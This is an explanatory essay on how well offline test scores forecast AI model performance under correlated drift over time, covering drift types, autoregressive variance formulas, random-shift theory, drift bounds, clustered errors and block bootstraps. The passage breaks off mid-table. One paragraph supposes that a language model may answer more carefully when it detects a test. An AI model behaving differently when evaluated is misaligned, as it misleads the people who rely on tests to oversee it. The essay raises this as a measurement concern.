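# Whether offline evaluations predict how AI systems perform when their inputs drift over time

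## Test scores, deployed performance and inputs that drift

An offline evaluation tests a machine-learning model on a fixed set of previously collected cases. Each case pairs an input with its right answer, such as a physics problem with its solution, or a nurse's triage note with whether the hospital admitted the patient. The evaluators run the model on every input, compare its outputs with the right answers and average the results into one score, such as the percentage correct. Once in use, the model receives inputs that did not exist when the evaluators assembled the test. Its deployed performance is the same measure computed on these live inputs. Anyone who picks a model by its test score is using that score to predict deployed performance.

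### The assumption behind the score

According to the textbook account in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026), error on cases held out of training is an unbiased estimate of error in deployment, provided that all the cases are independent draws from one probability distribution. The distribution can be thought of as a list of every case that could turn up, with the probability of each. "Unbiased" means that the estimate is right on average over many possible test sets, though it may be wrong for any single one. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, treats this assumption as the default in machine learning and gives the example of a cat detector that is built into a cat door and never updated.

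If test and deployed cases come from the same distribution, the test score will on average equal the deployed score. If the cases are also independent, the usual error bar around the test score is correct. A model that gets 84% of 1,000 independent cases right has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 82% to 86%. A thousand triage notes from the same two weeks of winter carry less information than a thousand from across the year. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision as the dependent ones. Even a correct interval accounts only for chance in the selection of test cases, not for deployed cases that come from a different distribution.

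Thomas and colleagues recall an early handwriting-recognition contest in which Census workers wrote the training data and high-school students wrote the official test data. The computer scientist Yann LeCun later re-divided the data so that the training and test sets each included both groups but shared no writers. This restored the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution, and it was possible because samples from both groups already existed. Developers can't do the same for drift over time because they have no samples of future inputs.

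### How the cases can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the test cases and that of the cases the system handles in deployment. Its most familiar form is covariate shift (a covariate is an input variable), in which the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer to each input stays the same.

A model that predicts at triage which children a hospital will admit can become less accurate when the mix of patients changes. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perth Children's Hospital in Western Australia averaged 161 emergency arrivals a day in January and 214 in August, the southern winter. In an invented example, a model is right about 70% of children with flu and 90% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 88% when a tenth of arrivals have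 flu and 80% when half do, although neither the model nor the correct decision about any one child has changed.

The mix of requests that chatbots receive changes with the school year. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) reports that American classwork and homework prompts to ChatGPT peak at more than 460 million messages a week during the school year and number above 180 million in summer. On Claude.ai, coursework fell from 19% of conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, which Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) attributes partly to winter holidays and partly to an influx of casual users. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*, a trade-press account of the same report, gives a fall of 12 points where students were on break and 5 points where they were not, so holidays do not explain the whole drop. A test set sampled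 from November's conversations would have given coursework about one and a half times its February weight.

Concept drift is a change in the right answer to the same input. If the hospital starts a home-monitoring scheme in July and sends home children whom it would have admitted in June, identical triage notes now have different outcomes. A student who asks a chatbot for this year's enrolment deadline needs a different date from the one that was correct last year. Dive into Deep Learning, which calls this concept shift, gives job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness as further examples. In its extreme example, the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same, so the pictures alone would not reveal the change. Someone who monitors only the inputs can therefore notice covariate shift but miss concept drift, because detecting it requires newly collected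 correct answers.

Holzinger and Colletti (2026) note in *Drift Happens* that these forms of drift occur together in practice. They also describe label shift, a change in how common each answer is. A flu season could easily bring all of them at once, with more coughs, a higher share of admissions, and full wards that lead doctors to send home a child they would otherwise have admitted.

Williams and colleagues use "concept drift" to mean the decline in a model's performance, while researchers on data streams often use it for any change in the distribution. Used narrowly, the term means a change in the correct answer for a given input, which keeps this cause distinct from its effect, a lower score.

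### Drift in which neighbouring days resemble each other

Flu does not strike a tenth of patients on Monday, half on Tuesday and a tenth again on Wednesday. It builds and fades over weeks, so Monday's share is a good guide to Tuesday's and a poor guide to the share three months later. The statistical name for this is autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. Freie Universität Berlin's *Basic properties of time series* defines it for times s and t as

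ρ(s,t) = γ(s,t) / √(γ(s,s) γ(t,t)),

where γ(s,t) is the covariance between the values at the two times. The result lies between −1 and 1. A run of fair coin flips has none.

*Chatbot Conversations in Physics Education* (2026) provides a small example by tracking requests to a university physics course's chatbot through September 2024. The chatbot received 19 requests on September 8, 57 around September 20, when the course was covering quantum mechanics, and 92 on September 26, the day of the first exam. A class stays on one module for days at a time, so each day's questions probably resemble the previous day's in subject as well as in number.

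Correlated drift is distribution shift over time in which nearby periods resemble each other more than distant ones. Recurring cycles can create exceptions. OpenAI reports that homework prompts rise on Sunday evenings, so a Sunday may resemble the previous Sunday more than the Friday just before it.

Such drift violates both parts of the assumption that cases are independent and identically distributed. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) attributes the loss of identical distribution to changes in the distribution and the loss of independence to dependence over time. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) argues that any stream whose distribution changes also shows dependence, because cases of the old kind stop arriving after the change, so the past carries information about what comes next.

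Whether this counts as dependence depends on what the observer already knows. If the observer knows today's true flu share, two children's arrivals may well be independent. If not, many coughing patients in the morning are evidence that there will be more in the afternoon. An evaluator trying to predict next month never knows the share in advance. The terminology is not settled, though. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) argue in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* that the usual definitions of drift need major changes when consecutive data points depend on each other.

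### The performance path

A little notation makes the forecast precise. Following Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, a benchmark of dated datasets, let P_t be the distribution of cases in period t. For a model f and a measure m that compares an output with the right answer y, the model's expected score in period t is

r_t = E[ m(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P_t.

The sequence r_1, r_2, r_3 and so on is the performance path. The window mean is its average over a stated stretch of T periods, (r_1 + … + r_T) / T, which gives each period equal weight. If flu days are both busier and harder, the average per patient will be lower than the average per day, so a comparison between a test score and live results depends on which average is used.

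Observed accuracy also fluctuates around r_t. The Perth hospital saw an average of 187 children a day, and for a model with an expected accuracy of 84%, that many independent cases give a standard error of about 2.7 points. A three-point dip on one day is therefore little evidence of a change, but the same dip every day for a fortnight probably means that r_t itself has fallen.

If a model is frozen, meaning its parameters do not change during deployment, every change in r_t comes from the cases. An adaptive model updates itself on its inputs, so its r_t also depends on which inputs it has already processed and in what order.

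### Level, ranking and spread

People use a single test score to predict three things. The first is the level, or whether the window mean will be close to the score. The second is the ranking, or whether the model with the higher score will also have the higher window mean. The third is the spread, or how far performance in each period will be from its average. The invented figures below, all in percent correct, show how a score can predict some of these correctly and not others.

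| Model | Offline score | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Four-month mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 92 | 88 | 80 | 76 | 84 |
| B | 82 | 85 | 86 | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| C | 78 | 72 | 71 | 70 | 71 | 71 |

Model A's score matches the level exactly. But if the score came from 1,000 test cases, its interval would be 82 to 86, which contains none of the four monthly values. A team would conclude that the score was too low if it checked in month 1, and far too high if it checked in month 4. Model C's score misses the level by seven points but correctly places C last. The scores rank A and B correctly for the first two months, but incorrectly over the four months as a whole.

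Thomas and colleagues call a switch like the one between A and B a ranking inversion. They also treat predicting a score and choosing a model as separate tasks, because errors that all models share don't change the ranking. If a flu wave lowers every model's score by six points, the predicted scores will be wrong, but the best model to buy will be the same. Rankings change when models respond differently to the same shift.

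Spread can be measured in more than one way. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) separate a model's average performance from its stability, which they measure by the average absolute change from one period to the next. Their full measure also counts changes in calibration error, the mismatch between a model's stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Model A's accuracy moves by 4, 8 and 4 points, an average of 5.3. If the same four monthly scores came in the order 92, 76, 88, 80, the average change would rise to 12 points, but the mean and range would stay the same.

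In correlated drift, as in the original order, small steps add up to a large change. The small steps make next week easier to predict, but bad days also cluster instead of being offset by good ones. Monthly averages therefore vary more, by an amount that can be calculated exactly with a variance formula. A single test score doesn't measure any of this, so a score of 84 could belong to model A or to a model that scores 84 every month.

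### Other reasons for a gap

A model can fall short of its test score without any drift if test items leaked into its training data, so that it answered them from memory. *SplitLight* (2026), a toolkit for inspecting recommender-system datasets, describes a related fault, temporal leakage, in which training data contain information that would not have been available at prediction time. Leakage makes the score too high from the first day, whether or not inputs drift. Testing the model on new questions of the same kind and from the same period reveals the problem. Leakage is easy to confuse with drift in old test sets, because the oldest items have had the most time to leak and also differ most from present conditions.

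Feedback is harder to separate because the cases do change over time, but the model causes the change. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose model links Oxford shoes to higher repayment rates than sneakers. Once the lender grants loans on that basis, applicants notice and all start wearing Oxfords, without becoming any more creditworthy. This changes both the mix of inputs and the correct prediction for an applicant in Oxfords. Neither change appears in records from before the launch, so no analysis of those records alone would have predicted either one.

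A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Given cues such as an artificial scenario or a well-known question, a language model might answer more carefully than it would for an ordinary user. These cues make test inputs different from live ones, but the difference isn't caused by the passage of time. Test cases that look exactly like live traffic would help, but newer questions will not if they carry the same cues.

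### What each kind of evidence can settle

Researchers can use theory to derive the spread that a given amount of autocorrelation produces, but they have to estimate that amount from data. Statistical methods estimate future error from past records, and their guarantees are only as reliable as their assumptions about how fast conditions change. Benchmarks with dated cases test many models on the same shift, so they are useful for studying how models rank as well as how well each one performs.

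Researchers measure how much mixing dates raises a test score by comparing a random split, which ignores dates when dividing data into training and test sets, with a chronological split, in which all test data are later than all training data. *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model*, a benchmark study of paediatric triage, acknowledges that its random split may overstate how well the model would perform in future periods. Stream experiments isolate the effect of order by presenting the same inputs in different orders. Order matters mainly for adaptive models, because a frozen model that handles each case separately has the same average score in any order.

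In a backtest, researchers predict performance in a past period using only earlier data, then check the prediction against what happened. They can repeat this over many periods to test predictions of how well models perform, how they rank and how widely their results spread, but archived data cannot contain the effects of a model that had not been deployed. Field studies of live systems capture those effects, though usually mixed with the effects of every other change in the same workplace. The most direct evidence comes from recording a forecast before a model's release and comparing it with live results afterwards, when the forecast can no longer be adjusted.

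## Theory: why correlated drift widens the spread of deployed performance

Suppose a frozen model is right 90% of the time in the long run, and a test of 10,000 independent cases has measured this almost exactly. Its accuracy in a particular month can still be several points away from 90%. The size of the gap depends on how much performance moves from day to day and how long each departure from the average lasts. An exact formula exists for a simple kind of drift. This kind of theory is mostly useful for predicting the spread of deployed performance, though it also shows when a ranking of models should stay the same. It is less useful for predicting the average level of performance, because it takes the long-run average as known.

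### Sampling noise and movement of the path

A month's observed accuracy varies through sampling noise around r_t and through movement of r_t itself. If cases are independent given the day's r_t, the two variances add up:

variance of observed monthly accuracy = sampling variance + variance of the window mean.

Heavier traffic reduces only the sampling variance. The Perth hospital averages 187 arrivals a day, or 5,610 cases in thirty days. For a model with 90% accuracy, sampling noise over that many cases has a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. A chatbot with a million conversations a month has almost no sampling noise, but its window mean still varies if the mix of requests drifts.

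### The variance of a window mean

The simplest model of correlated drift is a first-order autoregressive process. Each day's expected accuracy keeps a fraction f of the previous day's departure from the long-run mean μ, and a fresh random shock e_t comes on top:

r_t = μ + f (r_{t−1} − μ) + e_t.

The shocks are independent, with mean zero and constant variance. When f is between 0 and 1, the path keeps returning towards μ. The correlation between neighbouring days is f, and the correlation between days k apart is f^k. The process is stationary, meaning that its mean, variance and correlations are the same at every date.

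Let s be the long-run standard deviation of r_t around μ. The variance of a T-day average is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of days, divided by T²:

Var(window mean) = (s²/T²) × Σ_i Σ_j f^|i−j|.

Each of the T days pairs with itself and contributes 1. For every gap of k days there are T − k pairs, each of which appears twice and contributes f^k. The double sum is therefore

T + 2 Σ_{k=1}^{T−1} (T − k) f^k,

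and the remaining sum works out as f [T(1 − f) − (1 − f^T)] / (1 − f)². Substituting it gives

Var(window mean) = (s²/T) × [ (1+f)/(1−f) − 2f(1−f^T) / (T(1−f)²) ].

*T-statistic for Autoregressive process* (Benhamou, 2018) derives the same expression, with the uncertainty of investment returns as one intended use. When f is 0, the bracket equals 1 and the variance is s²/T, as it is for independent days. As f approaches 1, the bracket approaches T and the variance approaches s², so averaging over the month barely reduces the variance. The effective sample size, in days, is T divided by the bracket.

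In an invented example, μ = 0.90, s = 0.03, f = 0.95 and T = 30. At this f, the correlation between two days halves for about every two weeks between them. The term (1+f)/(1−f) is 39, and subtracting the second term, 19.9, leaves 19.1 in the bracket. The variance is 0.00057, so the monthly mean has a standard deviation of about 0.024. If the days were independent, it would be 0.0055. The 10,000-case test has a standard error of only 0.003.

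If monthly means are roughly normally distributed, 95% of them will fall between about 85.3% and 94.7%. A developer who read the test's 95% interval as a forecast for next month would expect a mean between 89.4% and 90.6%. The thirty days carry as much information about the long-run mean as 1.6 independent days would.

| Window | Standard deviation of the window mean | If days were independent | Effective number of days |
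|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.028 | 0.011 | 1.1 |
| 30 days | 0.024 | 0.0055 | 1.6 |
| 90 days | 0.018 | 0.0032 | 2.9 |
| 365 days | 0.0095 | 0.0016 | 9.9 |

In this example, a weekly average varies almost as much as a single day, and a full year's average is about as steady as the average of ten independent days. Systems with the same daily variability can differ greatly in monthly variability, depending on how persistent the drift is. With the same s, the monthly standard deviation falls to 0.015 at f = 0.8 and to 0.009 at f = 0.5.

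If the test cases came from the long-run mix of inputs, correlated drift doesn't bias the test score, and deployed performance still averages 90% over many months. But one month's performance is a weak check on that score, because a month at 87% is only 1.25 standard deviations below the mean.

Autocorrelation also makes recent performance useful for forecasting. Knowing yesterday's r_t reduces the standard deviation of the error in forecasting today's from 0.03 to 0.009. For the average of the next thirty days, the reduction is smaller, from 0.024 to 0.019, and the best forecast is only halfway between the long-run mean and yesterday's value. After a day at 86%, for example, the best forecast of the thirty-day average is 88%.

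### What a single month of data reveals

A team might estimate the uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation of the month's thirty daily scores by √30. This treats the days as independent, and it also uses too small a standard deviation. Benhamou (2018), in *A few properties of sample variance*, writes the sample variance as the average, over all pairs of observations, of half their squared difference. Days in one month are close together, so their scores differ less than those of days spread across several years.

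For the autoregressive path, the expected sample variance within a window is

s² × [ 1 − 2f/((1−f)(T−1)) + 2f(1−f^T)/(T(T−1)(1−f)²) ].

In the example, the bracketed term is 0.38. If traffic is heavy enough to ignore sampling noise, the typical day-to-day scatter is about 0.018 instead of 0.03, and dividing it by √30 gives a standard error of 0.0034. The correct standard error is 0.024, about seven times as large.

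Estimating f from the same thirty days corrects only part of the error. A large-sample formula in *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* (2020) gives the bias of a standard estimator of f as −(1+3f)/n for n observations. With f = 0.95 and n = 30, the bias is about −0.13, so the estimate would average 0.82. According to the paper, the formula is too crude for small samples, so this figure is only a rough guide. Putting 0.82 and the shrunken scatter into the variance formula gives a standard deviation near 0.010, less than half the true value. The team needs a longer history so that it can estimate the uncertainty with clustered standard errors or a block bootstrap, neither of which assumes independent days.

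### Why a ranking can survive

Someone choosing between two models needs only the difference between their paths. If the paths have standard deviations s_A and s_B and correlation c, the difference has variance

s_A² + s_B² − 2c s_A s_B.

If the two variances are equal, the variance of the difference is 2s²(1 − c), so a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 0.2s². If both models also have the same f and their shocks have a correlation of 0.9, the difference is also an autoregressive process, so the monthly formula applies to it. In the example, the monthly difference has a standard deviation of about 0.011, compared with 0.034 if the two paths were unrelated.

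Suppose model A is two points more accurate than model B in the long run. If the monthly differences are normally distributed, A is more accurate in about 97% of months when the two models' accuracies over time correlate at 0.9, and in 72% when they are unrelated. For a one-point lead, the figures are 82% and 62%. Test scores can therefore be a good forecast of which model will do better in a given month even when they are a poor forecast of how accurate either will be.

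The gap between two highly correlated models still varies if one reacts more strongly to the same change. Suppose flu waves move both models' performance in the same direction, but B's twice as far as A's. At c = 0.9, the monthly difference now has a standard deviation of 0.028, which is more than A's own monthly spread. Even with perfect correlation, the standard deviation would be 0.024, enough to reverse a small lead. Backtests of language models have measured how far real models share their errors.

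### Many small changes at once

The derivation so far took s and f as given. The random distribution shift model explains where they might come from. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, assume that many small, unplanned changes push the probability of every kind of case slightly up or down. Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Learning under random distributional shifts*, also assume that shifts are the sum of many small changes in a population and its environment.

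The construction starts with a parent distribution, which in the hospital example would be the long-run mix of patients and outcomes. It divides this distribution into m regions of equal probability, multiplies each region's probability by a random positive weight W with mean 1, and rescales the results to sum to one. The cases in one period are n independent draws from this reweighted distribution. Because each region covers both inputs and right answers, the weights produce covariate shift and concept drift together.

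For large m and n, the average of any measure over those n cases is approximately normal around its parent mean. Its variance is

(variance of the measure per case) × [ 1/n + Var(W)/m ].

The measure can be accuracy, scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The 1/n term is ordinary sampling noise. Var(W)/m doesn't contain n, so drawing more cases from the same period can't reduce it. Jeong and Rothenhäusler study the setting where this term dominates, and call their result a distributional central limit theorem.

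In the earlier example, a model with 90% accuracy has a variance of 0.09 per case, so a daily standard deviation of 0.03 corresponds to Var(W)/m = 0.01. If a test of 100 cases from one day is used to estimate long-run accuracy, its error has a standard deviation of 0.042. This falls to 0.0301 with 10,000 cases and 0.0300 with a million. A test drawn from a single day, however large, estimates long-run accuracy no more precisely than 100 independent cases from the parent distribution. Cases from other days would help, especially days far enough apart for their weights to be nearly unrelated.

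Random shift also inflates the variance of the gap between a sample from the original distribution and one from the shifted distribution. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) gives a factor for this inflation. With 10,000 cases in each sample and the numbers above, the factor is 51, so a typical gap is about seven times what sampling alone would produce. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) describes confidence intervals that account for both sampling error and random shift. To compute them, the analyst first estimates the size of the shift from known facts about the population.

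*Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to time by letting each region's weight depend on its own earlier values. If the weights follow a first-order autoregressive process with coefficient f, a frozen model's expected accuracy approximately follows one with the same coefficient, because that accuracy is close to a weighted sum of the regions' weights. Many small changes that persist from day to day should therefore produce roughly the simple path used earlier.

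They use the model to decide how much each past period should count when training for the next one. The expected extra error is the difficulty of the problem multiplied by the sum of a distributional part and a sampling part. When sampling noise dominates, pooling all past data is best. When drift dominates and the weights are autoregressive, it is best to give a share f to the latest period and spread the rest evenly over the history. At f = 0.95, yesterday would get about 95%. That makes sense for predicting today, but a forecast for the coming month would rely on yesterday much less.

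The theorem also matters for ranking models. The same reweighting affects both models being compared, but their accuracies drift together only as closely as their case-by-case results correlate in the parent distribution. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time, and exactly one of them is right on 8% of cases. Their accuracies over time then have a correlation of 0.56, and the monthly difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.023, almost as large as that of either model's monthly accuracy. To reach a correlation of 0.9, they would have to differ on only 1.8% of cases. By this reasoning, 0.9 is optimistic for any two models that often fail on different cases, unless the drift happens to favour cases that are hard for both, as a flu wave might.

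The model makes the testable prediction that drift inflates the variance of every measure by the same factor. Jeong and Rothenhäusler examined gene-expression data from 44 human tissues, treating each tissue as a shifted version of a common distribution. For 1,000 random pairs of genes, they compared how strongly the two genes varied together in one tissue and in another. A straight line explained 71% of the variation in one pair of tissues but only 2% in another. The model allows for both results, since some shifted distributions may resemble each other and others may not. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) applies the model to studies that several sites repeated under one protocol. These comparisons across tissues and sites provide little evidence about drift over time.

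The evidence from dated data is less direct. Jeong and colleagues added their weights to eleven existing training methods, training on yearbook portraits from before 1970 and testing on later ones. Accuracy rose for ten of the methods, and for ordinary training it went from 80.9% to 84.0%. In forecasts of stock-market volatility, their weights did about as well as the exponential weights already common in finance. This suggests that the weights are sensible, but neither experiment tested whether the variance formula predicts the spread of a deployed model's monthly scores.

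I would expect the independence of the regions to cause the most trouble in practice.

Jeong and colleagues call the independence of the weights a strong assumption. A flu wave makes every kind of coughing child more common at the same time, which has the same effect as having fewer regions and produces larger swings than independent weights would. They intend the model for the movement that remains after the analyst has removed trends and seasons, so the school calendar and the flu season need a separate forecast.

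### A bound for gradual change

Some drift never returns to a mean. A chemical sensor ages, for example, and its readings creep in one direction for years. Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, a single-author preprint, bounds how much a frozen model's performance can vary under such movement. Let r(t) now be the expected error or loss at time t, and pick a moment U at random from a deployment of length T. Then

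Var_U(r(U)) ≤ (T/π²) ∫₀ᵀ r′(t)² dt,

where r′(t) is the rate at which expected error changes. The proof takes two lines from a classical result, Wirtinger's inequality.

Suppose error rises linearly from 0.10 to 0.16 over a period T. Its true standard deviation over time is 0.06/√12, or 0.0173. The rate of change is a constant 0.06/T, so the bound on the standard deviation is 0.06/π, or 0.0191, which is only about 10% too high. The bound is much looser when error moves in repeated cycles. If error follows a smooth weekly wave for four weeks, the bound is eight times the true value.

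This variance is a different quantity from the spread of monthly means derived earlier. Landers's r(t) is an average over every course the inputs might take. For a stationary process, that average is the same at every date, so r′(t) and the variance are both zero. The autoregressive example is stationary. Its expected accuracy, averaged over all possible histories, is 0.90 on every day, but the means of the months that actually occur have a standard deviation of 0.024. Applying the inequality to one realised history would give the movement within that history, not the difference between one month's mean and another's.

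Landers's main theorem replaces r′(t) with properties of the model and its inputs:

Var_U(r(U)) ≤ (β²T/π²) ∫₀ᵀ E‖J_f(X_t) Ẋ_t‖² dt.

Here X_t is the input at time t, and Ẋ_t is its velocity, the speed and direction of its change. The Jacobian J_f lists how strongly the model's output score responds to a small change in each part of the input. The product of J_f and Ẋ_t is the rate at which drift changes the score. As a sensor ages, slow drift in its reading can add up to a large change in the score if the model relies heavily on that reading, but does little harm if the model barely uses it.

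The theorem assumes that inputs move along continuous paths with finite average squared speed, and that performance changes along those paths only through the accumulation of small movements. It also assumes that performance never changes faster than β times the score. Covariate shift alone doesn't guarantee this last assumption, because inputs can move into a region where the right answers are different while a flat model's score hardly changes.

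Landers tested this in a simulation by making the probability of each label vary across inputs. When that probability was constant, training the model to be insensitive to drift cut the variance of its loss from 0.0092 to almost zero. When the probability varied steeply, a similarly insensitive model still had a variance of 0.0055. The bound above failed in all 400 runs with a varying probability, though a version with an extra term for the changing labels held. The theorem doesn't cover concept drift over time.

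The theorem also requires continuous paths, which limits where it applies. A sensor reading can change continuously, but patients and chatbot prompts arrive as separate cases whose mix changes. The simpler inequality for r(t) is therefore easier to apply to them than the one with the Jacobian.

The main experiment therefore uses data from 16 gas sensors, collected over three years in ten chronological batches, with 128 input features and five gases to tell apart. Landers trained classifiers on batches 1 and 2, chose their settings on batches 3 to 5, and tested the frozen models on batches 6 to 10. He also used the first five batches to estimate four directions in which the readings were drifting. He then compared ordinary training with three alternatives, which penalised sensitivity only along those four directions, equally in all directions, or strongly along the four and weakly elsewhere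 (the mixed penalty). The table gives averages over ten runs and, for the mixed penalty, reports the version with the lowest validation loss.

| Training | Mean loss | Variance of loss across batches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.151 | 0.646 | 57.6% |
| Penalty along drift | 1.244 | 0.340 | 68.0% |
| Equal penalty in all directions | 1.267 | 0.021 | 50.3% |
| Mixed penalty | 0.987 | 0.179 | 66.0% |

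The equal penalty produced by far the steadiest model but also the least accurate one, so a small spread in performance does not imply high accuracy. Penalties along four random directions left accuracy at 57.4% and variance at 0.621, about the same as with ordinary training, so the choice of direction mattered. The result was weaker on a second dataset, of urban air quality, where directions estimated before deployment reduced the variance in only four of ten runs.

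These experiments test a training method that the theorem suggests. They don't show that the bound can predict the size of the variance before deployment. Landers comes closest to a forecast with a monitoring score that multiplies the squared speed of the drift by the model's sensitivity in the direction of the drift. On air-quality and electricity consumption data, the score averaged over two or three periods had a rank correlation of 0.31 to 0.35 with the squared change in loss in the following period. The electricity data covered only six monthly periods.

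## Statistical methods: estimating future error and its uncertainty from past data

The variance formula requires known values for the long-run average, the daily variability and the persistence of the drift. In practice, a team has to estimate all three, usually from one test set and at best a year or two of live cases whose correct answers are known. Most available methods measure the uncertainty of a past or present average. Forecasting next month's performance also requires an assumption about how much conditions will change.

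### What the usual error bar covers

If a model gets a fraction p of n test cases right, the usual standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the underlying assumption explicit: the questions are a random draw from an infinite, unseen pool. The error bar measures how far the score is likely to be from the model's average over that pool.

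An evaluation score varies by chance with the choice of questions and, for a language model, with random variation in its answers to the same question. Asking each question several times reduces only the variation from answers, and the variation from the choice of questions shrinks only with more questions. In one of Miller's examples, the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking each question four times instead of once then halves the variance of the score, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

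To rank two models, Miller recommends giving both the same questions and computing the standard error of the question-by-question differences in score. If the two models' scores vary equally and correlate at 0.5 across questions, this halves the variance of the difference compared with using separate questions for each model. In an example where the difference has a variance of 1/9 per question, Miller's formula requires about 970 questions to detect a three-point lead 80% of the time. These standard errors don't account for changes in the pool the questions are drawn from.

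### Test cases that come in groups

The formula also assumes that the evaluators drew each question independently. Reading tests often have a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong. The clustered standard error allows for this. Its square is

(1/n²) × Σ_c [ Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) ]²,

where s_ic is the score on question i in group c and s̄ is the overall average. The analyst adds up the deviations within each group before squaring. Deviations in the same direction therefore build up, while unrelated ones mostly cancel out.

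Suppose a team scores a triage model on 20 notes from each of five days, and the model gets 20, 19, 18, 15 and 13 right. Its accuracy is 85%, with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points if the notes are treated as independent. The daily average is 17 right answers, so the days deviate from it by 3, 2, 1, −2 and −4. The squares of these deviations add up to 34, so the standard error clustered by day is √34/100, or 5.8 points. The accuracy estimate is about as precise as one from 38 independent notes.

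Miller computed both errors for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, with several questions per passage. MGSM has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Naive error (points) | Clustered error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
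| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

A ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions give an estimate only as precise as about 1,030 independent questions would. If a model that solved an MGSM problem in one language always solved it in the other nine, the ratio for MGSM would be √10, or about 3.2. The measured ratio is 1.88, which suggests that solving a problem in one language only partly predicts solving it in the others.

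Clustering corrects for dependence among test items, but it still requires the pool of groups to stay the same and the groups to be independent of each other. Under correlated drift, neighbouring days are not independent. Grouping cases by day accounts for dependence within days but not between them, so in the earlier one-month example the estimated error would still be about a seventh of its true size. The groups have to cover much longer periods, perhaps whole seasons, and few teams have data from many such periods.

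### Intervals from small samples

The 1.96 multiplier comes from the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values are approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with few questions. They drew 100 true accuracies, evenly spread between 0 and 1, and generated 200 test results for each accuracy at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. The usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

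The formula fails most clearly when a model gets all of 20 questions right, because it then gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never make a mistake. The Wilson interval, which in effect adds about four imaginary cases, half of them right, runs from 84% to 100%. The correction is small at moderate sample sizes. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that finds 88% of the relevant texts. With 300 relevant texts, the usual interval is 84.3% to 91.7% and the Wilson interval is 83.8% to 91.2%. With 30, the usual interval is 76.3% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval is 71.9% to 95.5%.

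Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped questions. In small tests, neither the simple nor the clustered standard error gave intervals with the right coverage. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave the right coverage at every test size, but it had an advantage because the data were simulated from the model it assumed. When they changed how the true accuracies were distributed, here and in their other experiments, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the usual ones.

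Anglin finds that when texts are nested within people, an accurate interval needs both a smaller effective sample size and a correction for the number of people. In the triage example, days take the place of people, and there are only five. A standard correction for five groups raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.78, which gives an interval from 69% to beyond 100%. The five days therefore provide very little information about the model's long-run accuracy, and more notes from the same days would hardly help.

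### Resampling stretches of time

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by reusing the data. In the ordinary version, the analyst draws n cases at random from the n available, putting each one back after drawing it, and computes the score. After a thousand repeats, the scatter of the scores serves as an estimate of the standard error. This treats cases as independent, because it shuffles them out of their original order. The block bootstrap keeps neighbouring periods together:

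1. Compute the model's score for each day of the record.
2. Choose a block length and list every run of that many consecutive days. A 360-day record contains 331 overlapping runs of 30 days.
3. Draw runs at random, with replacement, until they fill as many days as the original record. For 30-day runs this takes twelve draws.
4. Join the runs together and average the scores.
5. Repeat a thousand times or more. The standard deviation of the averages is the estimated standard error.

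To rank two models, the analyst does the same with the daily difference between their scores, so days when both do badly cancel out.

Short blocks break up the dependence that the method is supposed to preserve, because the last day of one block is followed by a randomly drawn day at the start of the next. Long blocks preserve more of it but leave few different stretches to draw from. In the standard theory, the best length for estimating a variance grows with the cube root of the record's length, multiplied by a factor that rises with autocorrelation, so a record eight times as long needs blocks only twice as long.

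For the autoregressive path with s = 0.03 and f = 0.95, the true standard error of a 360-day average is 0.0096. The table gives the bootstrap's estimate, calculated as the square root of its expected variance, with non-overlapping blocks to keep the algebra simple.

| Block length | Number of blocks | Bootstrap standard error | Share of the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 360 | 0.0015 | 16% |
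| 10 days | 36 | 0.0043 | 45% |
| 30 days | 12 | 0.0063 | 66% |
| 90 days | 4 | 0.0073 | 76% |
| 180 days | 2 | 0.0064 | 67% |

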